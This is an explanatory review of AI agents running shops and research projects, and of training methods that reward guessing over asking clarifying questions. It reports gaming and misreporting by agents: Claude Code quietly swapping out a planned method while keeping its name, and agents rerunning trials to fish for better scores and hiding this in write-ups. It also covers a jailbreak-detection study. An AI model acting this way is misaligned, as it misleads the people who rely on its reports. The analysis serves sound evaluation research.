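Andon Labs has since moved to larger businesses. By August 2025 it had installed seven real vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, with more than $14,000 in sales, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). In 2026 it gave an agent called Mona a lease, a budget and full authority over a café in Stockholm. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) gives an enthusiastic account, but it was published after only about two weeks of trading, when curiosity may have brought in many of the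 customers.

Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco that opened in April 2026, is managed by Luna, an agent that runs on Claude models and has human employees. In August, Luna decided to dismiss a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Luna had forgotten the attendance rules it had written and needed a reminder. This is a simple form of context drift, since the rules still existed but the agent was no longer using them. Agents can lose track of rules about when to seek approval in the same way.

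*AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that people at Andon Labs reviewed Luna's decision to fire the worker and carried it out. Pandey adds that the case illustrates how agents struggle to act without a direct prompt. The worker was late for three quarters of their shifts, so Luna had plenty of reasons to act sooner. The delay is closer to the passivity of o3-mini in the original simulation, which spent long periods simply waiting for the next day. It is not an example of over-specification or false certainty.

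Schäfer reports in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* that the shop was still losing money in September, though its employees seemed content. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for it except marketing for Andon Labs. If publicity is part of the purpose, the shop's losses are a poor measure of how well Luna is doing its job.

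## Research projects carried out by agents alone

An agent doing research has to decide what exactly to ask, which experiment would answer the question, and when the answer is good enough to publish. It has no measure of success as simple as the bank balance that an agent running a shop can check. In 2026, several groups gave agents whole research projects and examined the results.

### Four attempts at a paper

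*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes a chain of six Gemini 2.5 Pro agents built to take a machine-learning project from idea to finished paper. One agent combined two published papers into a new idea, and the others turned the idea into hypotheses, planned experiments, judged the results, decided on revisions and outlined the paper. Claude Code, using Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4, wrote and ran the experiments and drafted the text. Four ideas reached the experiment stage.

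| Idea | What the agents set out to test | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| MARL-1 | Whether players of the card game Hanabi can learn an unfamiliar partner's signals | The agents never got past a skeleton of the code |
| WM-1 | Whether a planner that searches through possible futures copes better with chance | The code ran, but it used a different method |
| WM-2 | Whether a control program learns better from an image model's view of a scene than from raw pixels | The comparison method performed 95% below its established level |
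| AS-1 | Whether inconsistent answers reveal a jailbreak, an attempt to get around a model's safety training | The detector failed, and the agents wrote a paper about why |

The AS-1 paper appeared at Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required an AI system as first author and accepted 48 of 254 valid submissions. People ended most of the failed experiments and edited the paper, so the agents did not work entirely alone.

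### How a tree search became something else

WM-1 is the best case to follow, because its plan changed without anyone deciding to ask a different question.

A world model is a program that predicts the result of each action, and a planner uses those predictions to choose what to do. In the agents' example, a character crosses slippery ice next to a pit and sometimes slips sideways when stepping north. A planner that uses only the average outcome may send the character along the edge, because the average path is safe. The agents proposed a planner that searches a tree of possible outcomes, including unlikely slips. They also proposed training the planner and the world model together, so that the predictions would become most accurate where the planner depended on them.

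Two experts thought the idea worthwhile but warned, correctly, that it would be hard to build and take a lot of computation to run. Claude Code wrote a planner that handled one situation at a time, but its training loop gave the planner many at once. After an hour, the program had completed less than 1% of its training steps, and the cloud service it ran on cut off long jobs.

Claude Code treated the time limit as a fault in the method. It dropped the tree search and rewrote the program as an actor-critic, a standard design in which one network picks actions and another estimates how good they are. It kept the project's old name and said the new design preserved the central idea of training the parts jointly while being "vastly more efficient".

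The agent that evaluated the results did flag the name as a misnomer and the change as needing documentation. It also found that the experiment could not have tested the hypothesis, because the game was so easy that both the new method and the comparison method avoided nearly every disaster. The agents had also run the test only once, from a random starting point.

This is context drift that started with a learned default. Claude Code did have a time limit, but it should have responded by splitting the job up or asking for more time. Once it fell back on a familiar design, every later step made sense for that design, but none could answer the original question.

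The agents in MARL-1 showed the same tendency towards the familiar more clearly. They kept installing a version of the Hanabi software that is no longer maintained. They switched after being told to use another, but then attributed an unrelated error to the new software and went back to the old.

### Success declared over broken results

In WM-2, an instruction to follow "modern ML practices" led Claude Code to rewrite the comparison method, a well-known program called Dreamer, in a more popular programming framework. The rewritten version used zeros in place of the real rewards, so the part that learns which situations are valuable had nothing to learn from. The agents then tested their hypothesis against this broken version, and only the final evaluation established that the comparison was meaningless.

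The evaluation sometimes failed too. Trehan and Chopra found that the agents reported success despite obvious failures, and traced this to the evaluating agent reading Claude Code's summaries instead of the raw logs. Optimistic statements in the summaries were then used as evidence in the next stage. In its drafts, Claude Code called the work "the first ever paper" in its field or claimed "seminal contributions". People had to spot the defective outputs in AS-1 and tone down the claims.

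AS-1 succeeded partly because the agents changed their question. They had expected a jailbreak to make a model's safety training conflict with its tendency to follow instructions, so that repeated answers to the same prompt would differ in meaning. The detector based on this idea missed 85% to 98% of the harmful prompts. Well-trained models often refuse in nearly the same words every time, so their answers look consistent. The agent in charge of revisions proposed studying this failure, which became the paper's subject.

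WM-1 and AS-1 both changed direction after a setback, which is normal in research. The AS-1 paper reports that the detector failed, whereas someone who saw only the name of the WM-1 program would think the tree search had been tried. One weakness of AS-1 is that the first of its revised hypotheses was close to what the agents already knew from the failed test.

Trehan and Chopra sort the failures into six types: returning to training defaults, drifting from the plan, claiming success prematurely, forgetting earlier decisions, lacking a field's practical knowledge, and judging experiments poorly. They identified these types by reading through what happened in four projects, without counting the failures, and they did not test their remedies separately. The models they used are now old.

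### Two questions with unpublished answers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used a newer model and a much larger budget. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each question to an agent, which could not look up the answer. They then asked the researchers who wrote the papers, and who had spent months on the same problems, to review the results as they would a conference submission.

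Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in the OpenClaw harness and had six days, $3,000 of model use, computing time for experiments and open internet access. It could send drafts to a reviewing agent and to outside AI review tools.

The agents handled the engineering. They read the literature, fixed broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset complete papers. People stepped in only to correct a bug in the harness, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft. The authors also found the agents' initial hypotheses sensible and similar to their own early ideas.

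Both papers still failed. On a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), one scored 2 and the other 1.

### Why the authors rejected them

The paper that scored 1 was about models that make predictions from tables of data, such as hospital records. A model's accuracy may drop without warning when new data differ from the examples it was given. The task was to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy falls but not when the data change harmlessly, and that exploits something particular to this type of model.

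The agent tried a handful of signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could help. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap" and a "proof by example" fallacy. In Nguyen's own experience, these signals don't work, so the narrow finding was probably right. The agent showed false certainty when it extended that finding to every signal nobody had tried.

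The agent replaced the alarm it was asked for with one that uses only the model's outputs. Nguyen thought this was either identical to one earlier method or part of another. It beat two established methods on artificial changes to the data, but its score fell from 0.76 to 0.60 on real changes, where a score of 0.5 is chance. Even the result on artificial changes was doubtful, because the agent had written its own version of one competitor although the original code was public.

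The other question was whether a model's personality can be broken down into traits and controlled by adjusting its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The agent picked five traits: formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical. David Africa, the reviewer, saw no principle behind the choice, and the results did not hold when the agent tried ten. The main measurement was also nearly circular. The agent trained a model on cheerful text, for example, and then counted cheerful words in its output, which might show only that the model had learned vocabulary.

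Africa also objected that the paper never showed what the approach was good for. Its main result was that adjusting weights worked no better than an existing technique once both had the same capacity. But the reviewer was interested in one finding, that a model could take on the style of a badly behaved model without behaving badly.

Both reviewers found the writing close to unreadable. Africa described it as "dense and heavily hedged", while Nguyen praised the paper's honesty about its limitations but said it sometimes overstated them. The paper on alarms had pages of caveats, along with a claim of impossibility that its evidence could not support. Cautious language does not remove false certainty if the central claim stays the same.

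### Settling too early

Kirgis and colleagues had seen in trial runs that agents committed to an approach too soon, so they told these agents to explore for longer, but it made little difference. The agent working on personality planned about 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. The other abandoned all six of its approaches within 14 hours and never returned to any of them, though it had days left.

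The agents were hasty because they relied on small tests. Each agent started with its most ambitious hypothesis, tried it on a little hand-made or artificial data, and dropped it when the result was weak. Suppose a good idea has a 40% chance of passing such a test. An agent that tests three good ideas once each will discard all three about 22% of the time (0.6<sup>3</sup>), and then has to settle for a less interesting idea.

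The agents' own reviewing agent never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the authors raised later. It also pointed out that the failure of six signals does not show that no signal can work. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside review tool, which had recommended acceptance. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, and both papers exceeded the page limit.

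A repeat of the alarm project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex ended similarly. That agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left to test the best one properly. It did find a dataset with real changes, which the first agent had mostly done without.

There are good reasons to be careful with these results. The reviewers knew that an agent had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Africa and Nguyen are also co-authors of the study, whose core team includes people known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at runaway speed. The agents had to submit a paper and could not report failure instead, which probably encouraged the claim of impossibility. No human researcher attempted the same questions in six days for comparison. Even so, the circular measurement and the leap from a few failures to impossibility are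 faults regardless of who points them out.

### Trying to match a human invention

Reviewers' judgements are hard to compare between projects, so Epoch AI measured agents against a known improvement. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a better way of training a model. The benchmark was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method developed by people in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither agent had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

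The score is the share of SDPO's improvement that an agent's method achieves:

share = (agent's method − baseline) / (SDPO − baseline).

Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over the baseline, or 15% after a fair adjustment for its slower training. For example, if the baseline scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, a method with these results would eventually reach 53.5, but would have reached only 51.5 by the time SDPO finished training. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

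Both agents made their results look better than they were. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores. Because training is partly random, this makes even a useless method look helpful. If a method's scores have a standard deviation of one point across runs, the best of five runs will on average be about 1.2 points above the method's true level. In the example above, that difference would look like 12% of SDPO's gain.

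The agents' records show that they understood this. Fable 5 wrote that it was repeating runs "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model). Its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also dwelt on mechanisms that had very little effect, and they barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. Owen and Bye are unsure how much of this was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion. If the agents knew the scores were inflated, they misrepresented their results rather than being falsely certain of them, but either way a person would have to check everything.

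Kirgis and colleagues found nearly the opposite. Their agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence contradicted them, and the main agents caught five cases in which their assistants had misreported results. The difference may come from the assignments, because Epoch AI asked for a higher score, which an agent can inflate, while the agents writing papers could acceptably report a negative result. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the two studies had only one model in common, GPT-5.6 Sol.

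Newer models knew about SDPO from their training, so the test mostly measured how well they could carry out a known idea. Neither GPT-6 Astra nor Fable 5.1 matched the original SDPO. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding it, without saying so. Fable 5.1 began to build it, gave up after several disappointing experiments, and presented a different change, which added little, as its main contribution.

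The comparison is rather harsh on the agents, because SDPO worked and most human attempts to improve training don't. A human team with the same baseline and resources might well have found nothing either. Fable 5 was also at a disadvantage if, as Kirgis and colleagues report, Anthropic deliberately limited its ability to do advanced AI research. Neither point excuses the agents' write-ups.

These results may soon be out of date. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Still, Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that when Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work, none met its standard for an employee.

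### Known parts in new combinations

Sol's borrowing was typical of how agents design methods. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Designs AI*, collected 327 human entries on six machine-learning tasks, such as identifying birds in photographs and forecasting the weather. They broke each method down into modules and recorded the choice it made in each one. The distance between two methods is the number of modules in which they differ. For an agent's method *a* and the set *H* of human methods,

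distance(a, H) = the smallest distance between a and any h in H.

Suppose a bird classifier has four modules: the starting network, the way of cropping photographs, the training objective, and whether several models vote on the answer. If an agent copies a published classifier and adds voting, its classifier has a distance of 1 from the published one because only one module differs.

Six agents worked on each task with and without a folder of human papers and code, for a total of 72 combinations. The agent matched or beat the best human result in 10 of them, but eight of those were on a single task, classifying the emotions in short texts. Of all the agents' methods, 45.3% had a distance of 0 and 28.4% had a distance of 1.

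Yang and colleagues found that 96.8% of the agents' methods fell inside the space of human designs, but they counted a brand-new choice as inside the space if it fitted an existing module. They also found that 95.3% of the individual choices had already appeared in a human method, which is stronger evidence that the agents mostly reused known ideas. However, they did not measure how far each new human method is from earlier ones, and many human papers also recombine known parts.

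Staying close to known designs was usually sensible. In five of the six tasks, the best agent method differed from a human one in at most one module, and none of the 23 methods outside the space of human designs reached the top quarter for its task. A learned default can be a good starting point for research, as it was for the agent that guessed "a base" meant "sodium hydroxide".

The agents seldom looked anything up, which is more worrying. Agents with internet access searched for existing methods in only 2 of 60 combinations, and agents given the human papers opened 5.4% of them. An agent that doesn't know what others have done can't tell whether its method is new. This may help explain why Claude Code announced the "first ever" paper on a subject, though that case involved different models and tasks.

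Some newer models do go further when the target is fixed. In a contest to train a small image classifier as fast as possible, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly made minor adjustments to an existing record-holder, such as shortening the training schedule, while Fable introduced new ideas, according to *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*. Each solution was scored over 200 runs, so one lucky run would have little effect on its score.

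### Four thousand mathematics problems

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 open problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (Chen, 2026) gives OpenAI's estimate that each result used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro use. The agents in the research studies got much less done, although they had days, thousands of dollars and repeated reviews.

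The success rates alone don't show that models can do mathematics but can't do research. The model made progress on roughly 9% of the 4,000 problems, while Kirgis and colleagues had only two questions. If someone had picked two of the 4,000 problems at random, the model would have had an 82% chance of failing on both (0.907<sup>2</sup>).

The consequences of failure differ more clearly. OpenAI could leave more than 3,600 unsolved mathematics problems out of the release, but a failed research project still produced a finished paper, and somebody with months of experience had to read it closely to find out that the project had failed.

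This suggests that a fixed question and a checkable answer can partly substitute for a human checkpoint. A supervisor watching Claude Code would have stopped it from replacing the tree search. In mathematics, the problem statement provides the same check, because if a model proves an easier theorem without saying so, anyone who compares the two statements can see that the original is still unproved. The actor-critic program, by contrast, ran and produced numbers much as the tree search would have.

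But Epoch AI's agents also had a fixed target and a score, so a checkable answer has to mean something stricter than a number. When scores are noisy, the best of many is less trustworthy than a single score, so an agent can gain by trying again and hiding the failures. The validity of a proof, by contrast, doesn't depend on how many attempts it took. Running each solution 200 times brings a noisy score closer to that standard but takes more computation.

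The contrast is only suggestive, because the mathematics came from a different and probably stronger model, and OpenAI chose what to publish, whereas Kirgis and colleagues reported both of their failures. Training may also explain the contrast, since a model can practise far more easily on problems with checkable answers than on open-ended ones.

### The three withdrawn manuscripts

Less than 24 hours after the release, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two relied on a related construction. OpenAI also revised 14 others, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026).

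The withdrawals suggest that a checkable answer is not enough unless somebody checks it. Some results were checked more than others, and according to Chen, OpenAI had warned that results not written in a form a computer can verify might contain errors. This kind of verification catches mistakes such as a wrong sign that breaks an argument. Without it, the sign error spread to two more papers, much as one wrong belief about a delivery spread through an agent's emails.

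In other ways, the episode supports the claim. The fault was definite, OpenAI could explain what it broke, and nobody had to judge whether the work was interesting or the traits well chosen. The three manuscripts make up 0.4% of the release, or 2.4% with the 14 revised ones. These are minimum figures, because they include only problems found within a few days.

Some of the 14 revisions repaired proofs, but others corrected the statement of a result or clarified its assumptions. A computer check helps less with these because it confirms only that a proof establishes the statement in the code. A correct proof of the wrong theorem would pass, so a person still has to confirm that the statement is the one mathematicians care about.

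Checking a proof also cannot settle whether the problem was worth solving in this way. On the day of the withdrawals, a group of professional mathematicians objected that mathematicians "did not ask for this work" and urged colleagues to stop cooperating with OpenAI. According to 金融界, the group wants mathematics to centre on human understanding. Even if every proof is correct, 722 manuscripts in one day may do little to increase that understanding.

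## How training rewards guessing over asking

Training on problems with checkable answers is convenient, but it can teach a model to guess. If a grader marks only the final answer, a model that asks the user what they meant scores no better than one that gets the answer wrong. Developers also train models on people's ratings of single replies, where a question can look like an unfinished answer. Both pressures plausibly encourage guessing, but how much they cause is hard to measure. Several groups have recently tried to train models to ask instead.

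### When a guess beats "I don't know"

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare models to students who bluff in exams. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. Some errors about facts like birthdays are almost unavoidable after this stage, because nothing else about a person predicts their birthday. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to invent at least a fifth of birthdays. Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but they argue that the usual scoring rewards guessing instead.

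Suppose a right answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing and a wrong answer costs *k* points. A model whose answer is right with probability *p* can expect to score

p − k(1 − p)

by answering. This is more than zero when

p > k / (1 + k).

With no penalty (*k* = 0), the threshold is zero, so the model should always guess, even with a 1% chance of being right. With *k* = 3, it should answer only if it is more than 75% sure. At 60% it would expect to lose 0.6 points by answering, and at 90% it would expect to gain 0.6. (The preprint gives 2 as the penalty for a 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

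Penalizing wrong answers can reverse the ranking of two models. For example, two models might both answer 60 of 100 questions correctly without guessing. On the other 40, the first abstains, while the second guesses and gets 10 right and 30 wrong. With one point per correct answer and no penalty, the second model wins by 70 points to 60. If each wrong answer loses 3 points, the second model scores −20 and the first still scores 60.

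Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. One is SWE-bench, where a model's software repair either passes the tests or fails. They want benchmark designers to state the penalty for wrong answers in each question, as some exams do, so that a model can adjust how cautious it is. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tests products that answer questions from documents, and applies a penalty of 4 without disclosing it to the products. Under that penalty, a product should answer only when it is more than 80% confident. This measures how the products behave as sold, but a product tuned for a lower threshold would score badly even if it estimated its chance of being right perfectly.

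The threshold follows from arithmetic, and anyone can check how the ten tests award points, but the claim that such scoring has made models guess is an inference. Vempala calls the work "entirely theoretical" in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk about the paper he co-wrote. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) make the same argument in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature* in May. Researchers could test the claim directly by training two copies of a model that differ only in the penalty for errors. Kirichenko and colleagues found that models abstained less after reasoning training, which fits the argument, but that training changed more than the scoring.

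### What the threshold leaves out

Right-or-wrong grading gives a clarifying question the same zero as "I don't know", although a question can lead to a better answer. Suppose the agent at the clinic is 60% sure that "waiting times" means minutes in the waiting room. Guessing has an expected score of 0.6, and asking scores zero. If the grader waited for the manager's reply, and the agent then got it right 95% of the time, asking would have an expected score of 0.95, minus any deduction for interrupting her. Asking would score higher than guessing whenever that deduction was below 0.35, even with no penalty for errors.

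Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of an error doesn't cover mistakes that nobody could spot from the question and answer alone. In their example, a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobile phones.

The argument applies even less to a goal that nobody has settled. If the manager does not yet know what she wants, the agent's plan has no probability *p* of being right. A penalty for wrong answers wouldn't discourage most over-specification either, because a requirement for a booking page in three languages is neither true nor false.

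Kalai and colleagues suggest treating a long answer as an error if it contains any falsehood, though they add that degrees of error would be more natural. Under this rule, a plan with 20 independent claims, each 97% likely to be true, has only a 54% chance of counting as correct. With a penalty of 3 for errors, the agent would score better on average by withholding the whole plan, even though the manager would be better off with the plan and a note of its weakest claims.

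### Ratings of a single reply

Developers also train models on human preferences. Raters typically see a conversation and rank several possible next replies, and the model learns to produce replies like the ones they preferred. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that this discourages asking. Raters who don't see the rest of the conversation can't tell where a question would lead, and may prefer a complete but presumptuous answer. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones.

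Zhang and colleagues give the example "Who is the highest paid football player?" One user means soccer and expects Cristiano Ronaldo, while another means American football and expects Joe Burrow. If the model answers with either name, it satisfies only one of them. If it first asks which sport they mean, it can satisfy both, but a rater who sees only the model's question has no name to check.

Their remedy is to let the conversation continue before judging the question. Each simulated user replies according to what they meant, the model answers, and the question's score is the share of users who get the answer they expected. If a direct answer scores equally well, it is preferred, so that the model doesn't learn to ask unnecessary questions.

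The test used 1,960 questions and three small models. The scores below, out of 100, measure how well the models' answers matched those that different users expected.

| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, learned from examples | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, with questions scored on one reply | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
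| Always asks, with questions scored on the outcome | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, scored on the outcome | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Scoring questions on the outcome beat scoring them on one reply by 4 to 6 points. Both methods ranked questions only against other questions, so the comparison shows that single-reply scoring is worse at picking useful questions, but not that raters prefer an answer over a question. Zhang and colleagues did not test raters and say they only "speculate" about the cause.

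The gains may also come partly from hints in the simulated user's replies. GPT-4 played the user and had seen the expected answer. Zhang and colleagues threw out replies that contained the answer, but a reply can hint at it without stating it. On questions that annotators had marked as having one answer, scoring on the outcome beat scoring on one reply by about 7 points. On ambiguous questions, the advantage was only 2.5 to 5 points, though it should have been larger there if the benefit came from resolving ambiguity. Zhang and colleagues interpret the gain on clear questions as a sign that asking helps a model recover answers in general.

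The model that could choose whether to ask was poor at recognising ambiguity. The Llama 2 version agreed with the annotators on whether a question was ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for asking equally often at random. It was better at recognising when its own direct answer would be good enough.

### Practice with nobody to ask

Much recent training uses reinforcement learning with automatic checks. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that the score is often 0 or 1, which captures only a narrow notion of quality.

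In one common version, GRPO, training compares each attempt with others at the same task:

advantage = (mark − average mark) / standard deviation of the marks.

Suppose a coding task leaves out a detail, and a model tries it eight times. It guesses the detail correctly and passes twice, guesses wrongly and fails five times, and asks about the detail once. Nobody is there to answer, so that attempt fails too. The average mark is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct guess gets an advantage of +1.73, while each wrong guess and the question get −0.58. Training makes the correct guesses more likely and discourages asking as much as guessing wrongly.

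If all eight attempts fail, they all get an advantage of zero, and the model learns nothing from the task. When a task description is complete, asking wastes time, so discouraging it is correct. But a model trained mostly on complete descriptions may learn not to ask even when a description is incomplete. This would fit the behavior of models that call a question ambiguous and answer it anyway, but the link to training is another inference from the scoring rule. A direct test would have to train copies of one model on the same tasks, with and without a user to answer questions.

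Two experiments trained models with a simulated user available but no special reward for asking. In the first, a 7-billion-parameter model learned to ask about only 8.7% of ambiguous questions. In the second, GRPO barely improved a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy at judging when to ask, from 65.74% to 66.05%. These results suggest that adding a user is not enough if the model gets credit only for the final result. Both experiments served as baselines for methods meant to do better.

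### Paying for a useful question

The most direct remedy is to reward asking. *When and What to Ask* (2026) describes a scheme that deducts 2 points if the model answers too early, deducts 0.8 if its question covers none of the missing details, and awards 1 point if the question covers all of them. This scheme requires someone to list the missing details for every training request. *SpeakRL* (2025) also adds a separate reward for the quality of a question.

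Other methods judge a question's value by the effect of the reply. An early example, *STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024), repeatedly trained a model on the questions it had asked that made a good response more probable. After two rounds, the trained model's responses beat the original model's on 72% of tasks.

CIGAsk, from Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, separates how to ask from when to ask. For the first, it uses a frozen copy of the model to measure how much the user's reply helps:

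gain = log P(right answer | conversation with the reply) − log P(right answer | conversation without the reply).

For the second, it adds a bonus that depends on whether the request was ambiguous:

- +0.3 if the request was ambiguous and the model asked
- −0.3 if the request was ambiguous and the model didn't ask
- −0.3 if the request was clear and the model asked anyway
- 0 if the request was clear and the model didn't ask.

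The total reward is

score of the final answer + 0.3 × gain + bonus.

In one example, a user asks for a company's "operating loss carryforward amount" (past losses that it can set against future tax), and the table lists two years. An untrained model asks for more context, gets no useful information and answers 131,028. The trained model asks which period the user means, is told "as of December 31, 2019", and gives the correct figure of 73,260. If the reply had raised the probability of that figure from 40% to 80%, the gain would be log 2, or 0.69, adding 0.21 to the reward. The vague question would add almost nothing beyond the bonus for asking.

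Li, Wu and Meng trained Qwen2.5-7B and tested it on 1,952 questions about financial tables and text. They also removed each part of the reward in turn.

| Reward | Answer score | Asked: ambiguous questions | Asked: clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| Without the bonus | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Without the gain | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| Final answer only | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |

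The bonus mainly determined how often the model asked questions, and the gain made those questions more useful. Earlier training on about 1,300 conversations meant to teach clarification had not led the model to ask any questions in the test. A prompt that required it to ask a question every time lowered its answer score from 0.312 to 0.177.

The 26% rate for clear questions matters because only about 16% of the questions in this collection are ambiguous. If the test has the same mix, about 61% of the model's requests for clarification were unnecessary. Gemma-2-9B, trained the same way, asked for clarification on 81.3% of the ambiguous questions and only 3.1% of the clear ones, so about 17% of its requests were unnecessary. Its answers were nearly as good, at 0.774. All these figures come from single training runs, so some of the difference between the models may be chance.

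### Why an informative question can be useless

Learning more about a user doesn't always improve a decision. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent choosing between two flights that are on the same airline but arrive at different times. Asking about a deadline could settle the choice, but asking which airline the user prefers would not help, even though it would reveal something about the user.

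They therefore define the value of a question as

value of asking = expected result if the agent asks − expected result if it carries on.

One training method estimates what a question adds by stopping a conversation at some point and running it forward several times from there. In some runs the agent asks the question, and in others it carries on as it normally would, which may include asking something later. The simulated user wants the same thing in every run, so the average difference between the two sets of runs estimates the question's value.

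A small second model, the controller, learns to predict this difference and has the agent ask when the prediction is above zero. The value of asking also depends on what the agent does with the reply, since an agent that ignores the user's deadline gains nothing by asking for it. The controller therefore keeps training as the agent improves. Freezing it early lowered scores by 1.3 to 6.7 points on the six tests checked.

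The IN3 test mixes vague and complete instructions. After training, Qwen3-4B, a small model, asked for clarification on 85.6% of the vague instructions. It decided correctly whether to ask on 83.95% of all instructions, up from 65.74% before training. Its accuracy on the complete instructions must therefore have been below 83.95%, which means it asked unnecessarily on more than 16% of them.

An agent that asks questions may also still miss some of what the user wants. The trained agent recovered 67.58% of the missing details in the vague instructions, weighted by importance. On AskMind, a set of problems with information removed, it answered 48.37% of the problems correctly but obtained every missing detail in only 34.87%.

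Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, left the main agent unchanged and trained a separate small model to ask questions for it. They rewarded the small model for raising the average log-probability of the tokens in the user's true goal. Across five agents serving simulated customers of a shop and an airline, average success rose from 23.6% to 27.3%, with only 1.2 questions per task.

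These gains may look small because there was little room for improvement. The success rate of one agent, Qwen3-8B, rose from 15.4% to 17.8% with the trained questioner, and only to 18% when the researchers gave it the customer's full goal from the start. Most of its failures evidently had causes other than not knowing the goal, such as mistakes with the tools. This fits the earlier finding that in most steps of such customer-service tasks, the missing information is in the systems or the rules.

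### Training a model to state its doubts

A model that can't ask could at least say how sure it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, a paper that Kalai and colleagues cite, train a model to give a confidence *q* with each answer. If *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

c − (q − c)².

A wrong answer scores −0.81 if the model states 90% confidence and −0.09 if it states 30%. On average, the model scores highest when its stated confidence equals its probability of being right. For example, a model with a 60% chance of being right can expect 0.36 points if it states 60% confidence, but only 0.27 if it states 90%. Damani and colleagues report that training with this score brought stated confidence closer to actual accuracy without making the answers less accurate.

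This addresses false certainty more than guessing. The best expected reward is *p*², which is never below zero, so the model still has no reason to abstain, only a reason to admit that it is guessing. The clinic's agent also can't tell from an honest "60%" whether to ask the manager or check the booking log.

### Do the gains carry over?

Some of the training carries over to new tasks. Deng and colleagues trained their questioner only on shop tasks, yet it helped more on airline tasks (up 5.4 points on average) than on shop tasks (up 1.4). But the airline test has just 50 tasks, so 5.4 points is fewer than three extra tasks per agent. Another questioner, trained to score well on a different model's judgement of question quality, did equally well on the shop tasks but lowered one agent's success rate on the airline tasks from 14.3% to 8%. Agents trained with CLEAT also improved on two conversational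 games that Huang and colleagues had left out of the training.

The evidence for CIGAsk is less convincing. In two of its three main tests, "transfer" means that the same method worked after the researchers trained a new model on the new data. They also tested the model trained on financial questions on two general quizzes, where it asked for clarification on 5.6% and 9.4% of the questions. They interpret this as appropriate restraint. But the second quiz, NQ Open, is the source of the AmbigQA questions, and annotators marked about 56% of those as ambiguous. The low rate could equally mean that the model had learned little beyond spotting missing years in company accounts.

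All these experiments used simulated users, and the quality of the simulation affected the results. When Li, Wu and Meng replaced GPT-4o as the simulated user with a much smaller model, the trained model asked about only 46.2% of ambiguous questions instead of 87.3%. The smaller model gave a reply that matched the intent it had been assigned in only one of the eight conversations checked. A model gains less from asking if the replies it gets in training are muddled. Real users are probably easier to understand than the smaller model, but less patient and consistent than GPT-4o.

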